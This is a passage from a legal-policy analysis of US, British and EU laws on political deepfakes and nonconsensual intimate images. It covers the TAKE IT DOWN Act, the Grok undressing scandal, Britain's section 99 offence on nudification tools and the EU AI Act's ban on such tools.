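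Minnesota's law has survived on procedural grounds, so the constitutionality of its restriction on speech remains untested. Its wording still affected the outcome. The law requires specific intent, a requirement that had weakened South Korea's offence, so it does not cover a platform that passively hosts users' posts, and X had nothing to challenge. AB 2655 named platforms directly, which gave X an obvious right to sue. The intent requirement protects satirists less, since a political parodist may well hope to influence an election.

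Other states' laws have faced similar challenges in court. In September 2026 a federal judge in Montana sided with a political action committee accused of breaking that state's new deepfake law (Hansen, *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*). The Babylon Bee sued New Mexico in August over a rule requiring labels on AI satire.

### What better drafting could have fixed

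The changes in AB 502, California's 2026 rewrite, show which faults the state thought it could fix. The bill shortens the period the law covers to 30 days before an election and, for content about elections officials and equipment, 38 days after it. It drops the language about "electoral prospects" and instead covers content that would be "material to a voter's electoral decisions". Viewers of a fake can no longer sue, though the person depicted can. The label on a video needs to be only 4 per cent of the screen's height or width, whichever is less. The bill still defines "recipient", although no operative provision now uses the word.

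Parody was harder to protect. AB 502 exempts a fake if "a reasonable person would understand that the content was satire or parody". But content counts as materially deceptive only if a reasonable person would take it for an authentic record, so on a strict reading the exemption protects almost nothing that the law would otherwise cover. It may help when a cloned voice sounds real but the script is absurd, as in the Harris video, because it tells a judge to look at the whole work. In *AB 502* (2025), the Senate Judiciary Committee doubted that this change would be enough to protect the law from challenge. In the same document, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the First Amendment Coalition object that parody is protected whether or not everyone gets the joke, and that the law still reaches people who merely repost a fake.

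A careful reader could have found most of these problems on the day of the final vote. Simple arithmetic would have shown the problem with the label's size, and "recipient" clearly meant every viewer. Kohls's lawyers had their complaint ready almost as soon as the bill was signed. Haste cannot be the whole explanation, because the committee's April text had a safer clause that avoided the worst of the parody problem, and legislators replaced it.

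If Mendez is right about Section 230, California could not have saved a duty on platforms to remove users' posts by redrafting it, because Congress would have to create the exception. The First Amendment leaves more room for redrafting, but any state ban on false political speech must still overcome the argument that the remedy for false speech is to answer it.

California's best reply to that argument, set out in the findings of AB 502, is that voters start paying attention in the last weeks of a campaign, when a fake may spread faster than anyone can correct it. This is a serious point, but the 120-day window in AB 2839 undercut it, because four months leaves time for a great deal of correction. The 30-day window fits the reasoning much better. The state can also fairly say that the New Hampshire robocalls were real, that Mendez accepted its interest as compelling, and that a plaintiff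 under AB 2839 had to prove a violation by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases.

A narrower law would probably have given the state better odds in court. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court remarked that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. A ban on fakes that give the wrong polling place or date would fit that description and cover the robocall in the legislature's findings. Another narrower model was AB 2355, which Newsom signed the same month and Kohls did not challenge. It requires political committees to disclose when their advertisements contain AI-generated or substantially altered material, and does not apply to private satirists.

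## The US TAKE IT DOWN Act

A court struck down California's platform law because a state cannot override Section 230. Congress, which can, imposed its own duty on platforms in May 2025, covering sexual images instead of political ones. U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to publish real or synthetic intimate images of people without their consent, and gives online platforms 48 hours to remove them after a request. Scandal prompted the Act, but Congress spent ten months on the text, long enough for one senator to force changes and for civil liberties groups to publicly explain their objections.

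### From a Texas high school to a 409–2 vote

In 2023 a student in Aledo, Texas, took innocuous photographs of classmates, used software to make them look nude, and posted the results on Snapchat from an anonymous account. The school district could not act because this happened off school grounds. Parents failed to persuade the sheriff's office to step in, and Texas law on deepfakes covered videos but not altered photographs. Three of the victims moved to another school district. Several months later Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, contacted Snapchat, and the company removed the pictures within an hour.

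In late January 2024, AI-generated sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on the message board 4chan and on X, where one post drew more than 47 million views before it came down. Cruz later linked the two cases, arguing that platforms would remove such pictures of Swift and that a Texas teenager should not need a senator's phone call to get the same treatment. The obvious remedy was to give platforms a deadline for removing the images, and Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar included one in the bill they introduced in June 2024.

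Cruz asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent that September, but Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, objected. Over the next two months they negotiated amendments that specified which websites had to answer requests and required those sites to tell users about the process. Booker then became a co-sponsor, and the Senate passed the bill in December 2024. House leaders put it into a government funding package that collapsed, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended. Cruz reintroduced it on 16 January 2025. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent on 13 February, the House passed it by 409 votes to 2 on 28 April, and President Trump signed it on 19 May. The criminal offences took effect immediately, while platforms had a year to prepare.

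### What prosecutors must prove

The Act creates seven offences, which differ by the age of the person shown, whether the image is real, and whether the accused published it or only threatened to.

| | Adult shown | Minor shown |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Knowingly publishing the image through an online service | The same |
| Consent | Real image: the publisher knew or should have known that the person expected privacy. Fake: the person did not consent to publication | No such element |
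| Limits on content | The person did not voluntarily expose what is shown in a public or commercial setting, and it is not a matter of public concern | None |
| Harm or purpose | Publication was meant to cause harm, or did cause it | Intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or to arouse anyone sexually |
| Maximum prison term | 2 years | 3 years |
| Maximum for a threat to publish a real image | 2 years | 3 years |
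| Maximum for a threat to publish a fake | 18 months | 30 months |

The Act defines a "digital forgery" as an intimate image of an identifiable person that someone made with software, AI or any other technological means, and that a reasonable person, viewing it as a whole, would find "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction" of that person. The part about how the image is made is better than South Korea's definition because it covers both altered photographs and pictures that a model generates from scratch.

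The second half tests for deception, which is a poor fit for sexual images. Many of the crude composites in the Korean judgments that Han studied would fail it. A defendant might also argue that a visible label or watermark makes an otherwise perfect fake distinguishable. The phrase "viewed as a whole" gives that argument some support, and no court appears to have ruled on it.

The victim must be an "identifiable individual", meaning someone who appears at least partly in the image and whose face, likeness or other distinguishing characteristic, such as a birthmark, is displayed "in connection with" it. South Korea's Supreme Court held that a child does not "appear" in a composite that uses only her face. The American wording largely prevents that argument because appearing in part is enough.

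The definition is narrower in one respect than the 2022 law it is modeled on. That law, the U.S. Code's *Civil action relating to disclosure of intimate images*, lets victims of leaked images sue, and it also counts people whom viewers can identify from information posted with the picture. The 2025 Act has no such clause. If someone posts a headless nude with the victim's name and phone number in the caption, prosecutors would have to argue that a name is a "distinguishing characteristic".

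Congress did not define "publish". According to the Congressional Research Service's legal analysis, *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), a court could apply the word's ordinary meaning, to make something generally known, and conclude that sending an image to one other person is not publishing it. At least one federal court has read publishing more broadly, to include direct messages on Twitter, though in a case about a different provision. Under the rule of lenity, courts may resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The ambiguity matters a good deal because schoolchildren often share such images privately.

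The Act does not make it a crime to create, possess or view a fake. In this respect it is closer to South Korea's 2020 offence than to the offence that replaced it. It does punish anyone who threatens to publish a fake in order to intimidate, coerce, extort or cause mental distress.

The required state of mind is easier to prove than in the Korean offence. "Knowingly" usually requires actual awareness of what the material is, although the Congressional Research Service notes that courts sometimes accept evidence of wilful blindness. The Act does not make clear whether the publisher of a fake must also know that the person depicted did not consent. In *United States v. X-Citement Video* (1994), the Supreme Court extended "knowingly" in a child pornography statute to the age of the performers, and a defendant could argue that it should similarly extend to the lack of consent here. But few people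 who post a fake nude of a colleague could plausibly claim they thought she had agreed.

The drafters sensibly did not require intent to harm when the victim is an adult. Someone who posts fakes for money or amusement is guilty if the victim suffers psychological, financial or reputational harm. Oddly, proof of harm is not enough when the victim is a minor, and prosecutors must prove that the poster meant to humiliate or abuse the minor, or to arouse someone. This gap is probably small, because it is hard to post a fake nude of a minor without one of those purposes.

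Another element seems to have been copied from the offence about real images without much thought. A fake of an adult is covered only if that person had not "voluntarily exposed" what it depicts in a public or commercial setting. This condition makes sense for a leaked photograph, but it is unclear what it refers to in a fake, since the scene never took place. Someone who makes fakes of an actress known for nude roles might argue that she had already exposed her body commercially, and prosecutors would answer that she had never exposed this scene.

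The Aledo case fits the offence well. The student posted realistic nude images of recognisable classmates on an online service, and a jury could readily infer an intent to humiliate. If any of the pictures amounted to child pornography, federal laws with much heavier penalties would apply instead. The more likely obstacle to a federal prosecution is the offender's age, because federal law generally leaves offenders under 18 to state juvenile courts. For the Swift images, prosecutors would have had to show that each one could pass for a real photograph.

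### Whether the image must show nudity

Congress took the definition of "intimate visual depiction" from the 2022 law. It covers images that show a person's uncovered genitals, pubic area or anus, or an uncovered female nipple. It also covers images that show sexual fluids on or coming from the person's body, or the person engaging in sexually explicit conduct. The statute puts sexually explicit conduct third in the list about fluids, where it makes no grammatical sense. The Congressional Research Service nonetheless treats such conduct as covered, and a court would very probably do the same.

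An ordinary picture of a woman in a bikini meets none of these conditions, even if AI added the bikini. The omission became obvious around the start of 2026, when Grok, a chatbot from Musk's company xAI, was generating images of real people, including children, in bikinis on request, as Masnick, Beadon and Pfefferkorn recount on the technology site Techdirt.

The Act might cover a narrow set of clothed images. Federal law defines "sexually explicit conduct" to include a "lascivious exhibition" of the genitals or pubic area, and in 1994 Congress declared that such an exhibition need not be nude, according to a U.S. Code note. A fake that poses a clothed woman to draw attention to her crotch could therefore qualify. But the 1994 declaration was about child pornography, and applying it to images of adults would mean following a definition through three statutes to reach a criminal penalty, which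 judges may well refuse to do.

Whether the limit is a fault depends on what Congress wanted. The Aledo pictures were nudes, and a ban on nudes covers them. The definition made sense in 2022 because a real photograph of someone in a bikini usually shows what she chose to wear. That assumption doesn't hold for images made with software that changes clothes on request, but the 2025 drafters kept a definition written for real photographs. A careful reader could have seen the limit on the day of the vote, though perhaps not how soon it would matter. South Korea's wording, an image that could arouse sexual desire or shame, avoids this gap but is so vague that an American court would probably find it overbroad.

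### The duty to remove within 48 hours

The duty falls on a "covered platform", a website, app or online service that serves the public and mainly provides a forum for user content. It also falls on any service that publishes, hosts or makes available nonconsensual intimate images in the regular course of business. The Act exempts broadband providers, email, and sites that mostly offer material the provider has selected, such as a news site with a comment section.

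The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the Act's rules for platforms. Its business guidance lists social media, messaging, image and video sharing, and gaming platforms as examples of covered platforms. The law firm ZwillGen says collaboration tools, hosting services and community forums could also qualify. In their compliance guide, *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan think the test for coverage applies to each service separately, so a company whose main business is something else may still have to comply. The Act also extends the FTC's powers to nonprofit organisations, which it cannot normally regulate, so a volunteer-run forum could face the same 48-hour removal deadline as Meta.

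A valid request must be in writing and contain four things:

- the signature of the person shown or of someone authorised to act for them;
- enough information for the platform to find the image;
- a brief statement of a good-faith belief that the image is not consensual, with any relevant information that would help the platform decide;
- contact details.

The person requesting removal does not need an account or proof of identity. Once a valid request arrives, the platform must remove the image as soon as possible and within 48 hours, and must make "reasonable efforts" to find and remove known identical copies.

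The Act does not specify how alike two copies must be to count as "identical". Platforms usually match images by *hashing*, which reduces a file to a short code that other copies share. An exact hash changes if someone crops the picture or saves it in another format, whereas a perceptual hash tolerates small changes but sometimes matches the wrong picture. A cropped copy is arguably not "identical", so a victim may have to report each variant. The FTC suggests but does not require that platforms use hashes to stop images from reappearing and share the hashes with StopNCII.org, a service for adult victims, or with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

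The Act leaves some doubt about whether the removal duty covers fakes, which one more sentence in the bill would have settled. The criminal part treats "intimate visual depictions" and "digital forgeries" separately, but the removal part mentions only intimate visual depictions. The Congressional Research Service sets out two readings. Courts usually assume that different terms in one statute mean different things, which would exclude fakes. But the Act defines a digital forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction, which would include them. The FTC takes the second view, which is the better one because the Act's full title refers to "Technological Deepfakes".

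If the removal duty applies to intimate images in general, as the FTC reads it, it arguably covers crude fakes too, because the requirement that a fake be indistinguishable from a real image appears only in the definition of a digital forgery. Victims could then have a clumsy composite removed even when nobody could be prosecuted for it, but a politician could also have a satirical clip showing him naked removed.

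### Private messages and encryption

The Act exempts email but has no exemption for encrypted messaging. In an end-to-end encrypted service, only the sender's and recipient's devices can read a message, so the company cannot search conversations for a reported image. A recipient could forward the image to the company in a report, but the company still could not find copies in other people's chats.

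Such a company could argue from the text that a private chat is not a "forum", that a message to one person has not been "published", or that a copy it cannot see is not "known". The duty to search for copies also requires only reasonable efforts. But the Act lists "messages" among the kinds of user content that make a service a covered platform, and the FTC's guidance names messaging services without mentioning encryption. Before the deadline, the FTC chairman wrote to fifteen companies, including Meta, which owns the encrypted service WhatsApp.

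Civil liberties groups feared that companies would respond by weakening encryption, for example by having each phone check pictures against a list of hashes before sending them. The Act does not require this, and an exemption like the one for email would have ruled it out. The drawback of such an exemption is that people do share these images in private groups, as the Korean cases on Telegram show. The drafters left the choice to the FTC and the courts.

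### When the company's own model makes the picture

The Act does not make it an offence to generate an intimate fake or provide a tool that does so. The criminal part applies to any "person" who knowingly publishes one, which can include a company. But a company whose chatbot returns a picture only to the user who asked for it has probably not published it, whereas a user who posts the picture has.

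A chatbot that posts its pictures publicly on a social network is a harder case. The company's own system has made the image public, and Section 230 offers no protection against federal crimes. The Act's defence for those who merely provide access or a connection excludes anyone who creates the content. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the company published the image "knowingly". If a machine handled the request and no employee saw the result, they would have to rely on wilful blindness, for example by showing that managers knew what the system was producing and chose not to look.

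A social network must remove a nonconsensual intimate image on request even if its own chatbot made it. The removal duty less clearly covers a standalone image generator, because a tool that returns pictures privately is hardly a forum. If the duty does apply, the more likely basis is the provision on services that regularly "make available" such images.

On 20 May 2026 the FTC sent warning letters to twelve companies offering nudification tools, relying on the Act's definition of a covered platform. The FTC's template letter (2026) states that staff have reason to believe the recipient is a covered platform and is violating the Act because it has no process through which people can request removal. On that theory, a site built to undress women without their consent could comply by adding a request form and answering requests within 48 hours. The form would help few victims, since a woman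 may never learn that a stranger has used the site on her photograph.

This is a clear case of a duty that does not cover the conduct at issue. The FTC has another option, suggested by the letter's citation of a 2018 case in which the agency used its general powers to treat the disclosure of intimate images as an unfair practice. The FTC has not yet tested that approach on a company that only supplies the tool.

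### The dispute over removing too much

The strongest criticism of the Act is that it makes removing a lawful image much safer for a platform than leaving up an unlawful one. A platform that fails to comply faces civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. A platform that removes an image in good faith, because the circumstances make unlawful publication apparent, is protected from liability even if the image turns out to be lawful. If a post is worth one dollar to the platform, keeping it after a request makes financial sense only if the chance of a full penalty is below about 1 in 53,000. The FTC will pursue few cases, so the real risk may be low, but a single case could close a small forum.

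The TAKE IT DOWN Act does not penalise people who make false removal requests, and it has no procedure for the person who posted the material to contest its removal. American copyright law, the usual comparison, has such a procedure and allows damages against anyone who knowingly misrepresents that material infringes. The exceptions in the Act's criminal part for matters of public concern, medical education and reports of crime do not apply to its removal part. For example, a newspaper that posted photographs of naked prisoners abused by their guards would commit no offence, but a platform might still have to remove the photographs if one of the prisoners requested it.

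Opponents also worried about abuse by the administration. Trump had said he would use the law himself, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation warned that he would turn it against his critics. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns for victims of image abuse, supported the bill's purpose but also feared that platforms close to the administration might ignore genuine requests because they did not expect the FTC to pursue them, while other platforms might be overwhelmed by false ones. Trump had dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners shortly before the House voted.

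Supporters of the bill included the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and the Problem Solvers Caucus in the House counted more than 120 companies and organisations behind it, including Meta and Google. Their best argument for quick removal is that a platform can restore a lawful photograph it removed by mistake, but nobody can recall a fake that millions have seen. The removal duty also covers a narrow class of material, unlike copyright notices, which can target almost anything. Most political speech contains no nudity, so a false request against it would be invalid on its face.

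How far this answers the objection depends on whether platforms may check a request before acting on it. ZwillGen says that what exactly triggers the duty is perhaps the most significant open question. On a strict reading, the clock starts when a request contains the four items, whatever the image shows, while a looser reading lets the platform first decide whether the image is intimate and nonconsensual.

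The text favours the looser reading. It calls for information that helps the platform "determine" that consent was missing, which would be pointless if the platform had no decision to make. It also penalises only a failure to "reasonably comply". The FTC's guidance supports the same reading, since it advises platforms to tell people that they removed the reported content "or if not, why". But the guidance does not address false requests or wrongful removals, and the FTC has not promised leniency to a platform that refuses a request in good faith and turns out to be wrong, so a cautious lawyer would still advise removal.

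The need for fast removal does not justify all of these omissions, because a penalty for knowingly false requests or a right for the poster to appeal after removal would not delay it. Rushed drafting does not explain them either, since critics had publicly raised the objection before the House voted. A more plausible explanation is that few members wanted to vote against a bill about fake nudes of schoolgirls, so supporters had little reason to reopen a text that was certain to pass.

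### Enforcement since May 2026

The FTC (2026) began enforcing the removal duty on 19 May 2026 and opened a complaint site, TakeItDown.ftc.gov, for people whose requests a platform had ignored or who could not find a way to make one. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had sent his letters to the fifteen large companies, including Apple, Discord, Reddit, TikTok and X, the week before. The FTC (2026) announced the warnings to the twelve nudification companies the next day, and Ferguson said that platforms "no longer have any excuses". Such letters can help the FTC seek civil penalties of this kind, which generally require that a company knew, or should have known, that a rule forbade its conduct.

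On 23 September the FTC was still inviting complaints, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), from people who had received no response within 48 hours. It appears not to have sued any company under the Act by early December 2026. The Act does not require platforms to publish how many requests they receive, grant or refuse, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether platforms are removing too much, too little or both.

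Criminal prosecutors have gone further. The Washington Times (2026) reported that James Strahler, a 37-year-old from Columbus, Ohio, pleaded guilty in April 2026 to publishing digital forgeries, cyberstalking and producing obscene depictions of child sexual abuse. The local US attorney believed this was the first conviction under the Act. According to Court Watch's *The Rabbit Hole*, Strahler had uploaded fakes of a woman and her mother to an anonymous adult website, 23 of which allegedly showed the two in sexual situations with minors. *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reported that he was sentenced to 15 years that September.

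The 15-year sentence reveals little about the Act, because the charge under the Act concerned an adult victim and carried at most two years. Nearly all of the sentence must rest on the other two charges, which prosecutors could have brought without the Act. The Act did let them charge the publication of the fakes as a crime in itself. Because Strahler pleaded guilty, no judge or jury had to decide whether the images were indistinguishable from real ones.

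In June, the Justice Department also seized domains that had carried synthetic sexual images and videos of women without their consent, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). Seizure is a more fitting response than a removal form for a site that exists to publish such material.

The criminal part is likely to survive a free-speech challenge. By May 2025, the highest courts of six states had upheld comparable laws, most of them under strict scrutiny. The federal offence shares the features that helped those laws survive, including a demanding mental-state requirement and an exception for matters of public concern. The removal duty has no similar record of being upheld and lacks the public-concern exception.

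A platform that the FTC sued could also invoke Section 230. Congress could have written an exception for the new duty, as it has for federal crimes, but the Act does not mention Section 230. The FTC would have to argue that the later statute implicitly overrides the earlier one, which courts are slow to accept. It would have a reasonable case, since a removal duty that every platform could escape would be pointless. But Section 230 also defeated California's AB 2655, and Congress, the only legislature that could remove that obstacle, left the question to the courts.

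Victims cannot bring such a case themselves. The National Association of Attorneys General's *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery* notes that the Act gives them no express right to sue, and that whether the 2022 civil action covers fakes is unsettled. The DEFIANCE Act (*S. 1837*), which the Senate passed by unanimous consent in January 2026, would amend the 2022 law to include digital forgeries.

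## Bans on nudification tools after the Grok scandal

The TAKE IT DOWN Act punishes people who publish sexual fakes but barely regulates the companies whose software makes them. In 2026 Britain and the European Union both banned the software. The scandal that sped up both bans involved Grok, a general-purpose chatbot, so legislators needed a definition that would cover an ordinary product misused on a huge scale without outlawing ordinary products in general.

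### What Grok did on X

In late December 2025, Grok gained the ability to edit pictures on X. Users could ask it to alter a photo of someone else, and it posted the result publicly. On 3 January, Reuters reported a "flood of nearly nude images of real people", according to *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026). The people shown included private citizens, film actresses, the First Lady of the United States and children.

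The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X once sued, estimated from a sample of 20,000 pictures that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group counted pictures of people in swimwear or underwear as sexualised, so the number of nudes cannot be worked out from its estimate. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) puts the number of nude images in the thousands but gives no method.

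X first limited the image tools on its Grok account to paying subscribers, according to RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*. On 9 January three US senators complained that the same activity was still possible in Grok itself. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the chatbot that weekend. On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis.

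Officials disagreed about whether anyone had broken the law. Ted Cruz called the images a "clear violation" of the TAKE IT DOWN Act, although the Act's definition of an intimate image does not cover an ordinary bikini picture. Australia's online safety regulator reviewed some reports as potential child exploitation and found that none had so far met the legal threshold. Ireland's communications minister argued that the users who typed the requests were responsible, not X. Each of them was applying a law written for people who make or post pictures, but here a company's AI system had made and posted the images.

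### Purpose, capability and safeguards

A legislature can define a forbidden tool by its purpose, its capabilities, or its supplier's safeguards against abuse.

Tennessee adopted a purpose test in March 2024, after a song imitating the voices of the musicians Drake and The Weeknd became an online hit. Its ELVIS Act (Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security) allows lawsuits against anyone who makes available a tool whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce a person's photograph, voice or likeness without authorisation. This test suits a website that sells clones of famous singers but fits a general voice-cloning service poorly, because the same software can produce an authorised audiobook or an unauthorised imitation of Drake, and only the customer knows whether the use is authorised. The words "or function" may widen the test a little, since a function is what a tool does, whatever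 its maker intended. But a supplier with enough lawful customers can still argue that the unlawful use is not the primary one, even if that use has many victims.

A capability test would remove that argument. It would also ban nearly every good image generator, because a model that has learned what bodies look like can usually produce a nude unless something stops it. A skilled user can also make one with ordinary photo-editing software.

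A safeguards test allows a tool that can nudify images as long as its supplier takes precautions against that use. It suits a general chatbot better than the other tests do, but legislators must specify how effective the precautions have to be, and nobody yet knows how to make them perfect.

### Britain's two offences

Britain had already passed a law against making sexual fakes when the scandal began. Section 138 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence in England and Wales to create a "purported intimate image" of an adult without consent, or to ask for one. The offence does not require a plan to share the picture, so it avoids the gap in South Korea's 2020 law. But the government did not bring it into force until early 2026. Because of that delay, not the law's wording, people who asked Grok for a nude of a stranger in late December could not be guilty of the offence, though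 sharing such a picture was already a crime.

The British definition also covers more than the American one. The Sexual Offences Act 2003 treats breasts, buttocks or genitals as exposed when only underwear covers them. It has no such rule for swimwear, so it is unclear whether the definition covers an ordinary bikini picture.

Ministers were also planning to ban the tools. *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) traces the ban to the government's strategy on violence against women and girls, published in December 2025, and to an amendment by Baroness Bertin, who had written a review of online pornography. As in Kingdon's account, the scandal gave urgency to an existing proposal. According to Westminster Brief's *Social Media*, ministers promised the House of Commons on 12 January that they would make it an offence to supply tools designed to create nonconsensual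 intimate images.

Critics immediately pointed out a weakness in the ban. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, had written that it would apply only to apps whose sole purpose was to make fake nudes without consent. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, replied that such a ban might not cover Grok, according to MLex's *UK plan to ban nudification tools might leave Grok scope unclear* (2026). SWGfL, the charity behind the Revenge Porn Helpline, made the same objection to a "primary purpose" test. A service could escape the law by offering undressing as one feature among others, and the harm to victims would be the same.

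The government tabled its clause on 23 February, about six weeks after the promise, without the words "sole" and "primary". The clause became section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received Royal Assent on 29 April. The section came into force on 29 June and makes it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a thing "for use as a generator of purported intimate images". The test is whether a reasonable person, looking at all the circumstances, would consider that the accused was doing so. A "thing" includes a program, a service and information in electronic form, which is wide enough to cover the file of numbers that makes up an AI model. The maximum sentence is three years in prison, and managers who consented to a company's offence or connived at it are also guilty.

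Prosecutors do not have to prove what the supplier intended. An undressing site cannot escape liability by calling itself an art project, because a reasonable person would judge its purpose by what it offers. The supplier has a defence if it proves that it took all reasonable steps to prevent people from using the tool on someone who had not consented. The offence therefore combines a purpose test with a safeguards test, and the supplier bears the burden of proof on safeguards, as owners do under the Dangerous Dogs Act.

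That burden matters because the offence also covers tools for consensual images, as Hanson and Levitt confirm. An app for couples who want fake nudes of themselves is lawful only if its maker can show that it did everything reasonable to check consent. Section 99 has separate defences for criminal investigators, the security services and the regulator Ofcom, but none for an independent researcher who builds such a tool to study it. A company that only hosts a user's file is liable only if it learns what the file is and doesn't remove it promptly.

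### Whether section 99 covers Grok

The final wording improved on Kendall's plan, but the test in section 99 still depends on what a tool is supplied for. Undressing people need not be the tool's main purpose, so a labelled "undress" mode inside a general app would probably meet the test. Grok on X didn't need such a mode, because users could type what they wanted.

The strongest argument for prosecuting a company in Grok's position would rest on the phrase "all the circumstances". At launch, a reasonable person might see the tool as a picture editor. If the company left it unchanged after a week of public reports that people were using it to undress strangers in photos, that description would be harder to defend. But knowing that customers misuse a product differs from supplying it for that use, and a criminal court would probably resolve a real doubt in the company's favour. xAI is also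 American, and the Act extends to conduct abroad mainly for British nationals and organisations, so prosecutors would have to argue that the company supplied the tool in England or Wales.

Ministers relied on a separate power in the bill, not section 99, to cover Grok. In April the minister Sarah Jones told the Commons that this power would bring unregulated chatbots under the Online Safety Act 2023, Britain's main law on internet platforms. She said it would remove "any ambiguity" about services like Grok (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). General-purpose chatbots would have to remove illegal intimate images proactively or face enforcement by Ofcom. Jones argued that section 99 and this power together amounted to an effective ban.

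The power left most of the detail to later regulations. Viscount Colville complained in the Lords that it allowed ministers to rewrite a central part of the 2023 Act for AI services through regulations that Parliament could not amend. He also quoted its definition of the technology: "'AI' is short for artificial intelligence". Lord Davies of Gower, speaking for the Conservatives, objected that the vote on the power took place "outrageously late" at night. In the same debate in March, Baroness Doocey, a Liberal Democrat, said that peers had been racing the clock throughout the bill. The bill as a whole was not rushed, since it had spent 15 days in committee in the Lords, but the part written in response to the Grok scandal arrived near the end.

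Broad powers can make mistakes easier to fix. Baroness Levitt, the justice minister, argued in a related dispute that correcting a mistake in an Act takes another Act, whereas regulations can be changed faster. Romano's criticism of Sarbanes-Oxley supports the same argument. The drawback is that nobody can check the wording of rules that have not yet been written. Jones promised Parliament a progress report by the end of 2026.

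A parallel British offence has the same limit because it covers AI models designed to make child sexual abuse images. Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, pointed out that people can still make them with general-purpose models. Ministers had agreed to let the providers of such models test for this risk, which is legally awkward because the test itself can create illegal images. An amendment debated in the Lords on 2 March would have required providers to assess the risk.

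### Baroness Owen's amendments

Campaigners against the "primary purpose" test also looked to Baroness Owen of Alderley Edge, a Conservative peer. Her principal amendments, set out in Parallel Parliament's *All 8 Baroness Owen of Alderley Edge contributions*, dealt with the pictures and left the definition of a tool alone. She proposed:

- a duty on internet services to remove a reported image within 48 hours, with penalties for malicious reports;
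- a central register of hashes, so that platforms and internet providers could block known images;
- court orders to delete an offender's copies.

The penalty for malicious reports filled a gap in the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the American law she used as a model. She based her case for deletion orders on a journalist's finding that only three of 98 intimate image offences prosecuted in magistrates' courts over six months had led to an order depriving the offender of devices or material.

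The government accepted the 48-hour limit and a version of the deletion order. Owen thought the government's 48-hour rule was too weak because Ofcom judges whether a company has adequate systems, not whether it dealt with each complaint, so a platform could ignore one victim without breaking the rules. In March she asked for fines for each violation, a way for victims to complain to Ofcom, and a requirement to publish average removal times. Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister, objected that publishing average times would reward platforms for removing lawful pictures, and that Ofcom could already fine a company 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue.

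Peers had also proposed an offence of possessing a nudification tool. Jones rejected it because most people use these tools online without possessing them. That reasoning fits websites better than downloadable models, which people keep on their own machines.

### What Ofcom has found

Ofcom opened its investigation of X on 12 January 2026 and has not yet reached a decision on the Grok images. The investigation excludes xAI because, Ofcom says, the Online Safety Act limits its ability to investigate illegal images created by standalone chatbots (MLex, *UK online safety probe into X's Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI*, 2026). The case concerns whether X, as a social network, assessed and reduced the risk of such images spreading there. In February, Ofcom announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok, in which its researchers would use accounts and devices they controlled (Digital Policy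 Alert, 2026).

Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, records one concrete discovery. In certain conditions, accounts that had not proved their users were adults could still see pornography behind X's age checks. X fixed the fault when Ofcom raised it. Ofcom said the fault was not directly connected to the reports about Grok, and made no finding on X's duties to children. It then narrowed the case to illegal content and promised another update by the end of the year.

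After nine months of gathering evidence, Ofcom had therefore reached no provisional decision on the events that started the case. Part of the delay is due process, since X has a right to answer any provisional findings. The exclusion of xAI, however, follows from the Act's wording, which Ofcom could not change. The Act puts duties on services where users share content and on search engines, and a chatbot that returns a picture privately to one person is neither.

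### The European Union's ban

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus to simplify the AI Act, mainly by delaying and lightening existing duties. The proposal did not mention nudification. In March 2026 the Council, which represents the member governments, and the European Parliament each added a ban, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Legislators adopted the final text on 8 July, and the ban has applied since 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

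Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the final text. It prohibits AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video, audio or similar material of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without the person's explicit consent. A companion clause covers child sexual abuse material. Further paragraphs settle whom the ban binds:

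- A provider, which puts the system on the market or into service, breaks it if making such material is the system's intended purpose.
- A provider also breaks it if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent it and to correct misuse.
- A deployer, which uses the system, breaks it only by using the system for the purpose of making such material.

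The second rule was written for products like Grok. The test is whether users could repeatedly get nudified pictures with ordinary requests, and what the company had done to stop them. It does not matter that Grok also writes essays, or that xAI never intended it to undress anyone. Fines reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026).

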